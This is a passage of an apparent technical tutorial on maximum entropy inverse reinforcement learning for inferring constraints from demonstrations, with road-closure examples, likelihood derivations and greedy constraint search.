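# Inferring constraints from behaviour with maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy models

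## The problem of inferring constraints from behaviour

Constraint inference is the task of working out which actions or situations were off limits to an agent, given its behaviour and its goal. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. Most examples come from robotics and automated driving, because competent operators in these fields follow many unwritten rules. Maximum entropy models assign a probability to every course of behaviour open to the agent, so an observer can calculate how much better a proposed constraint would explain what the agent did.

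A driver wants the shortest trip home but takes the longer of two roads. If an observer is right about what she wants, something probably ruled out the shorter road, such as roadworks, a weight limit on a bridge or a ban on left turns. She may also have missed the turning. One trip cannot show which explanation is correct, but the detour is evidence of a constraint, and a detour of twenty kilometres is stronger evidence than one of two hundred metres.

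### States, actions and constraints

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A_s$ for each state, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$ for each step. An MDP is deterministic if every action has one certain outcome, and stochastic otherwise. For the driver, the states are junctions, the actions are turnings, and the reward is minus the distance driven.

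A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability with which the agent picks each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, whose total reward is

$$R(\xi) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ makes later rewards count for less. The expert is the observed agent, and a demonstration is one of the expert's recorded trajectories.

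Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought constraints into the maximum entropy framework, and their definitions have become the common starting point. A constraint set $C$ is a set of state-action pairs that the expert may not, or cannot, use. It can take several forms:

- A state constraint contains every pair whose state is $s_i$, that is $\{(s,a) \mid s = s_i\}$.
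- An action constraint contains every pair whose action is $a_i$, that is $\{(s,a) \mid a = a_i\}$.
- A feature constraint contains every pair that produces some amount of a feature $\phi_i$, that is $\{(s,a) \mid \phi_i(s,a) > 0\}$. A feature is any measurable property of a step, such as driving on grass.

Their example is a general model of cars, with states for speeds up to 500 km/h and actions for accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the law may forbid all states above 100 km/h, which is a state constraint. A particular engine may be unable to deliver more than 4 m/s², which is an action constraint. Only the engine limit is physically impossible to break, but both constraints have the same effect on the record, which contains no trajectory that breaks either.

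Imposing a constraint on an MDP means deleting the listed actions from each $A_s$. A state constraint deletes every action from its state, so an agent there would have no valid move. In a deterministic MDP, an agent that respects the constraint therefore also avoids any action leading into that state. Scobee and Sastry add those actions to $C$ too, and repeat until no new dead ends appear. For example, if the short road home has no exit before a closed bridge, the closure rules out the whole road.

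### Hard, soft and chance constraints

The constraints described so far are hard, meaning that the expert never violates them:

$$(s_t, a_t) \notin C \quad \text{for every } t.$$

A soft constraint limits the expected cost of a policy and so tolerates occasional violations. It needs a cost function $c(s,a)$, which is zero for harmless steps and positive for bad ones, and a budget $\epsilon > 0$:

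$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon.$$

An MDP with such a budget is called a constrained MDP. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a hard constraint is the limiting case in which the budget equals the lowest attainable cost, usually zero. Researchers also call a plain penalty in the reward "soft". Such a penalty is closely related to a budget, because algorithms for the budget problem typically convert the budget into a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost and maximise $r - \lambda c$.

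Chance constraints concern the risk attached to a single action. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, write them as

$$P(s_{t+1} = x \mid s_t, a_t) \le \psi(x) \quad \text{for every dangerous state } x.$$

Setting $\psi(x) = 0$ bans any action that could lead to $x$, and $\psi(x) = 1$ removes the constraint. In a deterministic MDP, an action leads to $x$ with probability 0 or 1, so any threshold below 1 bans every action that leads to $x$. The choice of threshold below 1 matters only when actions have random outcomes.

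A limit on the risk of each action can allow behaviour that a limit on the expected total for the whole trip would rule out. Suppose a driver on an icy road takes 300 bends, each with a 1 per cent chance of a skid. She satisfies a chance constraint with $\psi = 0.01$ at every bend, but can still expect three skids over the trip. A soft constraint that allowed at most one expected skid per trip would rule out the same drive.

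### The nominal model

To infer a constraint from an expert's behaviour, an observer needs a model of what the expert would have done without it. This nominal model is an MDP with the known reward but without the unknown constraints. The observer then infers which constraints to add to it. Scobee and Sastry distinguish two kinds of nominal model.

A generic nominal model is deliberately broad, like the model of cars that can reach 500 km/h, and usually comes with a simple reward such as minimising time or energy. The inferred constraints then narrow it down to one vehicle on one road. A baseline nominal model describes a particular system at a time when the observer understood it well, so the inferred constraints represent whatever has changed since. In one experiment, Scobee and Sastry recorded people walking across an empty floor, fitted a reward to those paths, and then inferred an obstacle's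 location from the paths people took around it.

The choice of baseline affects how to interpret an inferred constraint. A constraint inferred against a generic model may be a law, a physical limit, or a preference that the simple reward left out. A baseline fitted to the same kind of people in the same room should already account for most of their habits, so a new detour is more likely to be due to a new obstacle.

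### Why not infer a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the broader problem of inferring the reward an expert was maximising, given the expert's behaviour and an MDP without a reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and the set is large. It always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. The driver's detour could be explained by a dislike of traffic on the short road, a fondness for the river beside the long one, or many mixtures of the two. IRL algorithms therefore need a further principle to select a single reward, and maximum entropy was first used in IRL for this purpose.

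Inferring constraints is even harder when the reward is also unknown, because different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), the general name for learning constraints from demonstrations, usually fixes the reward in advance and infers only the constraints. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this assumption unrealistic for many applications, such as driving, where people differ in route and style but share the same traffic rules.

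Even with the reward fixed, one could attribute whatever behaviour it doesn't explain to a penalty instead of a constraint. Liu and colleagues use a small example to show how this can fail. A short route earns 10 and a long route earns 9, but the expert takes the long one. A ban on some state along the short route would explain this choice, as would any penalty greater than 1 on that state. A penalty of 1.5, for example, reduces the short route's total to 8.5. In a new environment where the long route earns only 8, an agent that learned the ban still takes the long route, but an agent that learned this penalty takes the short route through the forbidden state, because 8.5 is more than 8. A much larger penalty would have prevented this, but the demonstrations give only a lower bound on its size.

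Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off formally in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The penalty approach, which they call inverse reward correction, has a smaller theoretical upper bound on the number of samples it needs, by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$, though the gap in practice may be much narrower. But it transfers less well, because a change in the rewards or the dynamics can cancel out the correction. For learned cost functions, they prove that safety carries over wherever the critical regions of the old and new environments overlap.

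The main practical reason to infer constraints is that they can transfer to other tasks or agents. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar view by studying how to learn rewards in the presence of constraints. They argue that learned rewards will transfer efficiently only if the model includes safety explicitly. Some constraints transfer better than others, since a speed limit applies to every car on the road but an acceleration limit of 4 m/s² applies only to a car with a particular engine.

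Constraints are also easy to combine. If we infer from one group of drivers that a bridge is closed, and from another that a street is for pedestrians only, both constraints apply to all drivers. Penalties estimated against two different rewards can't be added together because they have no common scale.

The case against penalties is even stronger for soft constraints, because sometimes no penalty can replace the constraint. Lindner and colleagues prove two results that show this. As an example, suppose that drivers may use a fast bridge on at most half of their trips on average. The best permitted policy crosses it half the time, at random. In an ordinary MDP with a penalty on the bridge, random crossing is optimal only if crossing is exactly as good as the alternative. Crossing every time is then optimal too, although it breaks the limit. A single penalty also can't produce this tie for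 two groups of drivers who value the bridge differently. If the bridge is worth 1 unit of reward to one group and 3 to another, the first needs a penalty of 1 and the second a penalty of 3. Kim and colleagues get around this second problem by scaling the learned constraint separately for each task.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) raise a more basic problem of interpretation in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. When the unknown part of the model is a penalty, an observer may be unable to tell whether the expert avoided a state because of the penalty or because going elsewhere served the task better. Chou et al. therefore assume a known cost function, which lets the observer separate states the expert had no use for from states the expert would have used if possible.

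### Candidates without a ranking

Chou and colleagues' method uses the same reasoning as the driver example. The observer knows the expert's cost function, the dynamics, the control limits, and the start and goal. If the demonstration is optimal, any lower-cost trajectory that reaches the same goal and satisfies the known constraints must violate an unknown one, because otherwise the expert would have taken it.

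The method begins by generating such trajectories with a technique called hit-and-run sampling. Starting from one trajectory in the set of cheaper ones, it moves a random distance in a random direction without leaving the set, and repeats. It then divides the space into cells and gives each cell $z$ an unknown value $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is safe. Every demonstration and every cheaper trajectory contributes one condition:

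$$\sum_{z \in \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \in \text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1.$$

Any assignment of zeros and ones that satisfies all the conditions is a candidate, and an integer program (an optimisation over whole-number variables) can find one.

A single trajectory that outperforms the demonstration is weak evidence, because it shows that at least one of its cells is forbidden but not which. If it crosses ten cells of unknown status, it rules out only one of the 1,024 possible labellings, the one in which all ten are safe. Chou and colleagues learn more from each sample by holding most of the demonstration fixed and varying a short stretch. If only one point changes, the cell it moves into must be forbidden.

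They tested the idea on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, where the expert takes the shortest safe path. Before any demonstration, there are $2^{25}$ possible forbidden sets, about 33.6 million. Four demonstrations, used only as proof that the cells they visit are safe, cut the number to 256. Inferring that each shorter trajectory the expert passed up must cross a forbidden cell cuts it to 3. These last three cannot be told apart, because no task on the grid offers a shorter path through just one of the two cells still in doubt. In general, the identifiability of the constraints, or how far behaviour can narrow the candidates, depends on the tasks and the dynamics as well as the amount of data.

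Choosing among the remaining candidate sets is the difficulty that matters for later work. An observer can accept only cells that are forbidden in every candidate set, but in Chou and colleagues' experiments this recovered much less than the true forbidden region. They also let the user supply an "energy" function that scores each candidate, so that the program can pick the one with the lowest score. In several experiments the score penalised differences between neighbouring cells, which favours solid blocks over scattered cells. This is a sensible assumption for furniture but a poor one for no-entry signs, and in either case it comes from the user rather than the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry's main criticism is that the method accepts a ranking function but gives no way to decide which function ranks constraints best.

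Imperfect experts require more such choices. In a test with people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated any route with a cost below 90 per cent of the demonstration's as certainly unsafe, and let the probability of being unsafe fall linearly to zero as the cost rose to that of the demonstration. They set both the cut-off and the linear decrease by hand. There is also a computational problem. Kim and colleagues, discussing a later version of the method, object that uniform sampling of better-than-expert trajectories is hard in high-dimensional problems, and Chou and colleagues call the grid their method's largest shortcoming.

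The basic version of the method gives the same weight to every trajectory with a higher reward than the demonstrated one, whether it would have saved the driver twenty kilometres or two hundred metres. A model in which a trajectory's probability rises with its reward takes the size of the saving into account. When the demonstrations avoid a state, the case for a constraint is stronger the more likely an unconstrained expert would have been to pass through that state.

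## The maximum entropy model and the likelihood of a constraint

The maximum entropy (MaxEnt) model gives each feasible trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R(\xi')}.$$

The rationality parameter $\beta \ge 0$ sets how strongly the expert favours higher reward. At $\beta = 0$ the expert chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the choice approaches perfect optimisation. At $\beta = 1$, a trajectory with one unit less reward than another is 2.7 times less likely, and one with ten units less is about 22,000 times less likely. The partition function $Z$ sums over all feasible trajectories so that the probabilities add to one.

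Researchers first used this formula to learn rewards. Constraint inference uses the same formula, but part of the original justification no longer applies.

### Deriving the distribution

The entropy of a distribution measures how uncertain its outcome is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_\xi P(\xi) \log P(\xi).$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms. In 1957, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that a person with partial knowledge should pick the highest-entropy distribution consistent with that knowledge. Any other choice would add information that the person doesn't have.

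Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this principle to learning from demonstrations. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(\xi) = \theta^\top f(\xi)$, where $f(\xi)$ is the vector of feature counts along the trajectory, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. The observer averages the expert's feature counts to get $\tilde f$, then looks for a distribution over trajectories that gives the same averages. Any such distribution has the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are, because the reward is linear in the features.

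Usually many distributions match the observed averages. Suppose three roads of 2, 3 and 4 km lead home, and an observer knows only that a driver's average trip is 2.425 km. The driver might take the short road 57.5 per cent of the time and the middle road otherwise, or the short road 78.75 per cent of the time and the long road otherwise. These distributions have entropies of 0.68 and 0.52 nats, and each rules out a road without evidence. The maximum entropy distribution with the same average gives the short, middle and long roads probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and has an entropy of 0.83 nats.

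To find this distribution in general, one maximises the entropy with a Lagrange multiplier for each condition:

$$-\sum_\xi P(\xi)\log P(\xi) + \theta^\top\Big(\sum_\xi P(\xi) f(\xi) - \tilde f\Big) + \mu\Big(\sum_\xi P(\xi) - 1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\xi)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\xi) - 1 + \theta^\top f(\xi) + \mu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\xi)}}{Z(\theta)}.$$

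The multipliers on the feature conditions are the reward weights. In the road example there is one feature, length, and its weight is $-1$ per kilometre. Ziebart and colleagues point out that choosing the weights $\theta$ to maximise the probability of the demonstrations gives the same answer. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's average feature counts minus the model's, so it is zero exactly when the two match.

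Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a justification from game theory. A forecaster announces a distribution, and an adversary then picks the true distribution from those consistent with the data. Her loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome. She minimises her worst-case expected loss by announcing the highest-entropy distribution consistent with the data. In the road example, her expected loss is then 0.83 nats whichever distribution the adversary picks, because the log-probability she gives a road depends linearly on its length and all the distributions he can pick have the same average length. If she had given the long road zero probability, her loss would be infinite the first time the driver took it.

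### Summing over trajectories

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all to compute $Z$ is rarely practical. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the goal instead. In a deterministic MDP, with $s'$ as the state that action $a$ leads to and no discounting, the recursion is

$$Z(\text{goal}) = 1, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{a \in A_s} e^{\beta R(s,a)} Z(s').$$

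$Z(s)$ is the sum of the weights of all the ways to finish from $s$. The probability of taking an action in $s$ is the fraction of this sum that comes from the ways that start with that action. Imposing a constraint means leaving the forbidden actions out of the sum and running the recursion again.

The sum can diverge if trajectories have no maximum length. Suppose that every step has a reward of −0.5 and leaves two ways to continue. Each extra step doubles the number of trajectories but multiplies the weight of each by 0.61, so the total weight grows by a factor of 1.21 per step. Constraint inference on finite problems usually avoids this by setting a maximum length.

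The MaxEnt model compares whole trajectories, so it can give different probabilities from a model that compares actions one at a time. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turning. The MaxEnt model gives each route a probability of one third. An action-based model, which scores each turning by the best route beyond it, gives the lone route one half and the other two a quarter each. The action-based model would also give different probabilities for the same routes driven in the opposite direction. If an observer suspects that the lone route is closed because nobody takes it, the missing traffic is half of the expected total under the action-based model, but only a third under the MaxEnt model.

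Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their road network had over 300,000 segments, and they described each route with 22 features. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. The MaxEnt model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the actual one, compared with 77.3 per cent for the action-based model and 72.4 per cent for a model that always picked the fastest route. The MaxEnt and action-based models differed more in average log-probability, at $-6.85$ and $-7.91$ respectively, so the recorded routes were on average nearly three times as likely under the MaxEnt model.

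This is good evidence that the model describes route choice better than the alternatives they tested. The model still did not predict a fifth of the distance. An observer who used such a reward to look for road closures could mistake some of that ordinary variation between drivers for evidence of a constraint.

### A known reward and unknown constraints

Ziebart and colleagues had to infer the reward, given the set of possible trajectories. In constraint inference, the observer knows the reward and has to infer that set. The MaxEnt distribution now serves as a model of how the expert would behave under any proposed constraint set.

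Feature matching can't justify using the maximum entropy distribution to infer constraints. A driver who avoids a closed road takes longer trips on average than the nominal model predicts, and the observer treats that mismatch as evidence of a constraint instead of adjusting the weights to remove it. The distribution therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on the demonstrations.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the MaxEnt formula for an expert who settles for a good enough result. Suppose the expert's expected reward is $\varepsilon$ below the best possible, and nothing else is known about how the expert chooses. The highest-entropy distribution with that expected reward is again given by the MaxEnt formula, now with a fixed reward and $\beta$ determined by $\varepsilon$. On the three roads, an average of 2.425 km is 0.425 km worse than the best, which gives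 $\beta = 1$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, $\beta$ is infinite, and if $\varepsilon$ is 1 km, the expert chooses at random.

The observer must then supply a value for $\beta$. As *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out, choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. This is harmless in reward learning, because the fitted weights absorb the scale. Scobee and Sastry also fold $\beta$ into the reward, but their reward is fixed before constraint inference starts, so its scale must already be correct. A baseline nominal model can supply that scale from earlier behaviour, but a generic reward such as "minimise distance" does not determine it. A later section covers the effects of a wrong $\beta$.

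### How a constraint changes the distribution

Let $P_0$ be the MaxEnt distribution on the nominal model and $Z$ its partition function. Imposing a constraint set $C$ removes some trajectories. Their total probability under the nominal model is the eliminated mass $m(C)$:

$$m(C) = \sum_{\xi \text{ violates } C} P_0(\xi).$$

The remaining trajectories keep their weights $e^{\beta R(\xi)}$, but the sum of the weights shrinks to $Z(C) = (1 - m(C))\,Z$. Each remaining trajectory therefore has the probability

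$$P_C(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} = \frac{P_0(\xi)}{1 - m(C)}.$$

This is the ordinary formula for conditional probability. The constrained distribution is the nominal distribution conditioned on the event that the trajectory obeys $C$.

It is also the smallest change to the nominal distribution that satisfies the constraint, if one measures change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

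$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_\xi Q(\xi) \log \frac{Q(\xi)}{P(\xi)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $Q$ gives some probability to a trajectory that $P$ makes impossible. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, include a short proof of this classical result. Take any distribution $Q$ that puts all its probability on trajectories that obey $C$. On those trajectories $P_0(\xi) = (1 - m(C))\,P_C(\xi)$, and substituting this into the definition gives

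$$D(Q \,\|\, P_0) = D(Q \,\|\, P_C) - \log(1 - m(C)).$$

The last term is the same for every $Q$, and the first reaches its minimum, zero, when $Q = P_C$. So $P_C$ is the closest distribution to the nominal one, at a distance of $-\log(1 - m(C))$. The same quantity reappears below as the evidence for a constraint.

Whether a real expert would adapt to a constraint by making this smallest change is an empirical question. Conditioning leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two permitted routes unchanged, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the shortest of the three roads closes, the model divides its traffic between the middle and long roads in the ratio 0.245 to 0.090, even if the middle road runs beside the closed one and the long road goes around the other side of town.

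The property follows from some plausible theories of choice. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* considers one class of models in which people perceive the value of each option with random noise. It reports that, with at least three options, the property holds exactly when the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which also leads to the MaxEnt formula. But the expert described above, who settles for a good enough result, need not have the property. If she kept her average shortfall at 0.425 km after the short road closed, she would take the middle road 57.5 per cent of the time. Constraint inference normally holds $\beta$ constant, which would imply 73.1 per cent for a $\beta$ of 1.

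The same property makes the eliminated mass sensitive to how finely the model divides behaviour into trajectories. *LESS is More* (2020) discusses this as the duplicates problem, in which adding a copy of an option distorts the choice probabilities. Suppose a more detailed map shows the short road as two parallel lanes, each counted as a separate trajectory of 2 km. The probability of using the road rises from 0.665 to 0.799, although neither the road nor the driver has changed. An observer who sees no one use the road now has stronger evidence that it is closed.

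Conditioning also makes it impossible to tell a constraint on the expert from a filter on the records. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) use the Monty Hall puzzle to show that conditioning on a true fact can give the wrong answer if one ignores how the fact was learned. Demonstrations can have a similar problem. If a taxi firm records only trips longer than 2.5 km, the 2 km road will never appear in its records. The recorded trips will have the same distribution $P_C$ as if the short road were closed, even if drivers use it every day.

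### The gain in likelihood

The likelihood of a constraint set is the probability of the demonstrations if that set were in force. For $N$ independent demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ in a deterministic MDP, Scobee and Sastry write it as

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} e^{\beta R(\xi)},$$

provided every demonstration obeys $C$. If even one violates it, the likelihood is zero. (When actions have random outcomes the formula holds only approximately, which is why later methods use causal entropy.)

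To measure the evidence for $C$, compare this with the likelihood under no constraint. The product over demonstrations is the same in both and cancels, which leaves

$$\log \frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid C)}{P(\mathcal{D} \mid \varnothing)} = N \log \frac{Z}{Z(C)} = -N \log(1 - m(C)).$$

Each demonstration therefore adds $-\log(1 - m(C))$ nats to the log-likelihood. This is 0.01 nats for a constraint that eliminates 1 per cent of the nominal probability, 0.69 for one that eliminates half, and 4.6 for one that eliminates 99 per cent. To maximise the likelihood, the observer looks for the constraint set that eliminates the most nominal probability without ruling out any demonstration.

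An unconstrained expert avoids everything in $C$ on a given trip with probability $1 - m(C)$, and on all $N$ trips with probability $(1 - m(C))^N$. The likelihood ratio is one divided by this last probability, so the demonstrations strongly support a constraint when an unconstrained expert would be very unlikely to avoid $C$ on every trip.

Because the rewards of the demonstrations cancel, five trips on the 4 km road support the closure of the 2 km road exactly as much as five trips on the 3 km road. The 4 km trips are less likely than the 3 km trips, but by the same factor whether the 2 km road is open or closed. They might point to a further constraint on the 3 km road, or to a mistake in the assumed reward.

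If there are only two roads and the longer one adds $\Delta$ kilometres, one trip along it favours a closure of the shorter road by $\log(1 + e^{\beta\Delta})$ nats. At $\beta = 1$ per kilometre, a 200-metre detour yields 0.80 nats and a 20-kilometre detour yields 20. An unconstrained driver would choose the first detour 45 per cent of the time and the second about twice in a billion trips. In practice, drivers miss turnings far more often than that, but the exponential formula covers only deliberate choices between better and worse routes.

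Maximising the likelihood over $C$ is the same as minimising the KL divergence $D(P_\mathcal{D} \,\|\, P_C)$, where $P_\mathcal{D}$ gives each demonstrated trajectory its observed frequency. This divergence is infinite if any demonstration violates $C$. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, stress that the KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the distributions matters. Conditioning finds the $Q$ that minimises $D(Q \,\|\, P_0)$, which they call an information projection. Fitting a model to data puts the data distribution first, which they call a moment projection.

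Because no demonstration may violate $C$, a single recording error that places a trip on a road prevents Scobee and Sastry's method from learning that the road is forbidden, even if a thousand other trips avoid it. They acknowledge this limitation and name occasional violations as a subject for future work.

### Three routes and five demonstrations

The three roads in the earlier example have rewards $-2$, $-3$ and $-4$. With $\beta = 1$, their weights are $e^{-2} = 0.135$, $e^{-3} = 0.050$ and $e^{-4} = 0.018$. These sum to $Z = 0.203$, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. An observer records five trips, all on the second road.

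| Forbidden roads | Probability of the second road | Likelihood of all five trips | Added gain per trip (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.0009 | – |
| First | 0.731 | 0.209 | 1.094 |
| First and third | 1 | 1 | 0.313 |

Forbidding the first road removes 0.665 of the probability, so the log-likelihood of each trip rises by $-\log(0.335) = 1.094$ nats. Over five trips the likelihood rises by a factor of 238. This makes sense, because a driver who liked short trips would have used an open 2 km road at least once.

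Forbidding the third road as well raises the log-likelihood by another $-\log(0.731) = 0.313$ nats per trip and makes the observed trips certain. Over five trips, the likelihood becomes almost five times higher. But the case for this second closure is much weaker, because if only the first road were closed, there would still be a $0.731^5$, or 21 per cent, chance that all five trips missed the third road. The driver may have had no reason to go the long way.

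In every problem, adding an unobserved state-action pair to $C$ can't rule out any demonstration, and it either removes some probability from the alternatives or leaves them unchanged, so the likelihood never falls. Scobee and Sastry conclude that, if any set of pairs is allowed as a constraint, the optimal solution is always to forbid every pair that does not appear in the demonstrations. This is overfitting, because the result describes the particular trips recorded instead of the rules behind them. A planner using these constraints could make only moves that appear in the demonstrations, although it could combine them in new ways. For example, if one trip enters a junction from the north and leaves to the east, and another enters from the south and leaves to the west, the planner could still enter from the north and leave to the west.

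With more demonstrations, any particular open road is less likely to be missing from the data. If the third road is open, the chance that no trip uses it is 4 per cent with ten trips and 0.2 per cent with twenty. But a realistic problem contains many more low-probability trajectories than anyone can record, so some permitted actions will always be missing.

The overfitting comes partly from Scobee and Sastry's assumption that all constraint sets are equally probable in advance, which they use to arrive at maximum likelihood. If every subset of state-action pairs is a candidate, this assumption gives each pair a 50 per cent chance of being forbidden. Few observers would accept a probability that high for road closures, for example.

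A prior that makes closures less likely changes the result. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the Bayesian alternative, which multiplies the likelihood by a prior to compute a posterior distribution over constraints. Suppose that each road independently has a 5 per cent chance of being closed. After the five trips, the probability that the first road is closed is 94 per cent, and the probability that the third is closed is 19 per cent. To find the single most probable constraint set, one can subtract a penalty of $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ nats from the log-likelihood for each closure. Over five trips, the first closure raises the log-likelihood by 5.47 nats, which exceeds the penalty, but the third raises it by only 1.57, so only the first is included. After ten trips on the second road, the third closure would have raised it by 3.13 nats and would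 be included too.

Scobee and Sastry suggest restricting the candidates to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising a set for its size. Their own algorithm adds simple constraints one at a time until the improvement becomes too small. Liu and colleagues describe the aim as finding the smallest set that explains the expert's behaviour. All of these require a choice that the demonstrations don't determine, such as the 5 per cent prior above. Likelihood ranks the candidates, which Chou and colleagues left to the user, but the user still has to decide how much evidence a constraint needs.

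## Greedy constraint search in finite deterministic problems

With three roads, an observer can list every possible set of closures and compare their likelihoods. A map with 100 junctions has $2^{100}$ possible sets of closed junctions, about $10^{30}$, which is far too many to check. Scobee and Sastry instead use a greedy search, which adds simple constraints one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the likelihood most, without planning ahead.

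### The candidates

At each step the search considers only the smallest constraints of each type, which forbid a single state, a single action or a single feature. To compare all three on the same scale, Scobee and Sastry turn every state and every action into an extra yes-or-no feature, such as "the agent is in state $s_i$". An MDP with $k$ ordinary features then has $k + |S| + |A|$ candidates. Their test grid has 81 states, 8 actions and 3 features, so the search scores 92 candidates in each round instead of all $2^{92}$ combinations.

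This restriction limits what the search can find. For example, a ban on turning left at one junction covers a single state-action pair. Closing the junction or banning all left turns would forbid too much, and the demonstrations will probably contradict both. The search can find the real rule only if the observer has defined a feature for it.

The size of the candidates also affects which one the search selects. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, warn that a larger forbidden region can "explain away" more of an expert's apparent mistakes, and they recommend candidates of equal size. Suppose the candidates include a whole district and one street inside it. Closing the district eliminates every trip that closing the street would, and usually more. If the demonstrations avoid the whole district, the search will favour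 the district even if only the street is closed. Scobee and Sastry's candidates are unequal by design, since an action or a feature can occur in many states.

### Two passes through the model

A candidate constraint's score is its eliminated mass, the probability that an expert unaware of the constraint would violate it. A backward pass computes how such an expert would behave, and a forward pass uses that behaviour to compute each candidate's score.

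The backward pass is the recursion for $Z(s)$ with a time index, because the number of steps left affects what the expert can still do. Suppose that every trip must reach the goal within $T$ steps. Then $Z_t(\text{goal}) = 1$ at all times, $Z_T(s) = 0$ for every other state, and

$$Z_t(s) = \sum_{a \in A_s} e^{\beta R(s,a)} Z_{t+1}(s'), \qquad \pi(a \mid s, t) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s,a)} Z_{t+1}(s')}{Z_t(s)}.$$

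The policy $\pi$ reproduces the MaxEnt distribution over trajectories one action at a time.

Ziebart and colleagues follow this with a forward pass that starts from the initial state, applies the policy step by step, and adds up the expected number of visits to each state. Reward learning needs these totals because a trip earns a state's reward on every visit. They give the wrong answer for constraints, because a constraint eliminates a trip only once, however many times the trip breaks it. Suppose that 30 of every 100 unconstrained trips cross a bridge once, and another 10 visit a car park five times each. The expected counts per trip are 0.3 for the bridge and 0.5 for the car park, but closing the bridge would eliminate 30 trips and closing the car park only 10.

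Scobee and Sastry therefore change the forward pass to record whether a trip has met each feature yet. Let $D(s,t)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at time $t$, and let $\Phi_i(s,t)$ be the probability of being there and having already met feature $i$. Let $\phi_i(s,a)$ be 1 if a step produces the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The update is

$$\Phi_i(s', t+1) = \sum_{(s,a) \to s'} \pi(a \mid s,t)\Big[\Phi_i(s,t) + \phi_i(s,a)\big(D(s,t) - \Phi_i(s,t)\big)\Big],$$

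where the sum runs over all the steps that lead to $s'$. If a step produces the feature, the bracket equals $D(s,t)$, since every trip that takes the step has now met the feature. Otherwise it equals $\Phi_i(s,t)$, and nothing new happens.

For example, suppose that 40 per cent of all trips are at a certain junction, including 15 per cent of all trips that have already been on grass. Half of the drivers there take a grass track and half stay on the asphalt, whether or not they have already been on grass. The total that have been on grass rises from 15 to 27.5 per cent, made up of the 20 per cent on the track and 7.5 per cent on the asphalt. Ordinary counting would have added the full 20 per cent to the original 15, counting some trips twice.

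At the end of the horizon, the sum of $\Phi_i(s,T)$ over all states is the share of trips that ever met feature $i$. This share is the eliminated mass of the constraint that forbids the feature, and a single forward pass computes it for all the candidates. Stocking and colleagues mention the alternative of running the backward pass once for each candidate, with that candidate forbidden, and comparing the resulting values of $Z$. This takes a similar amount of arithmetic.

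### Choosing a constraint and repeating

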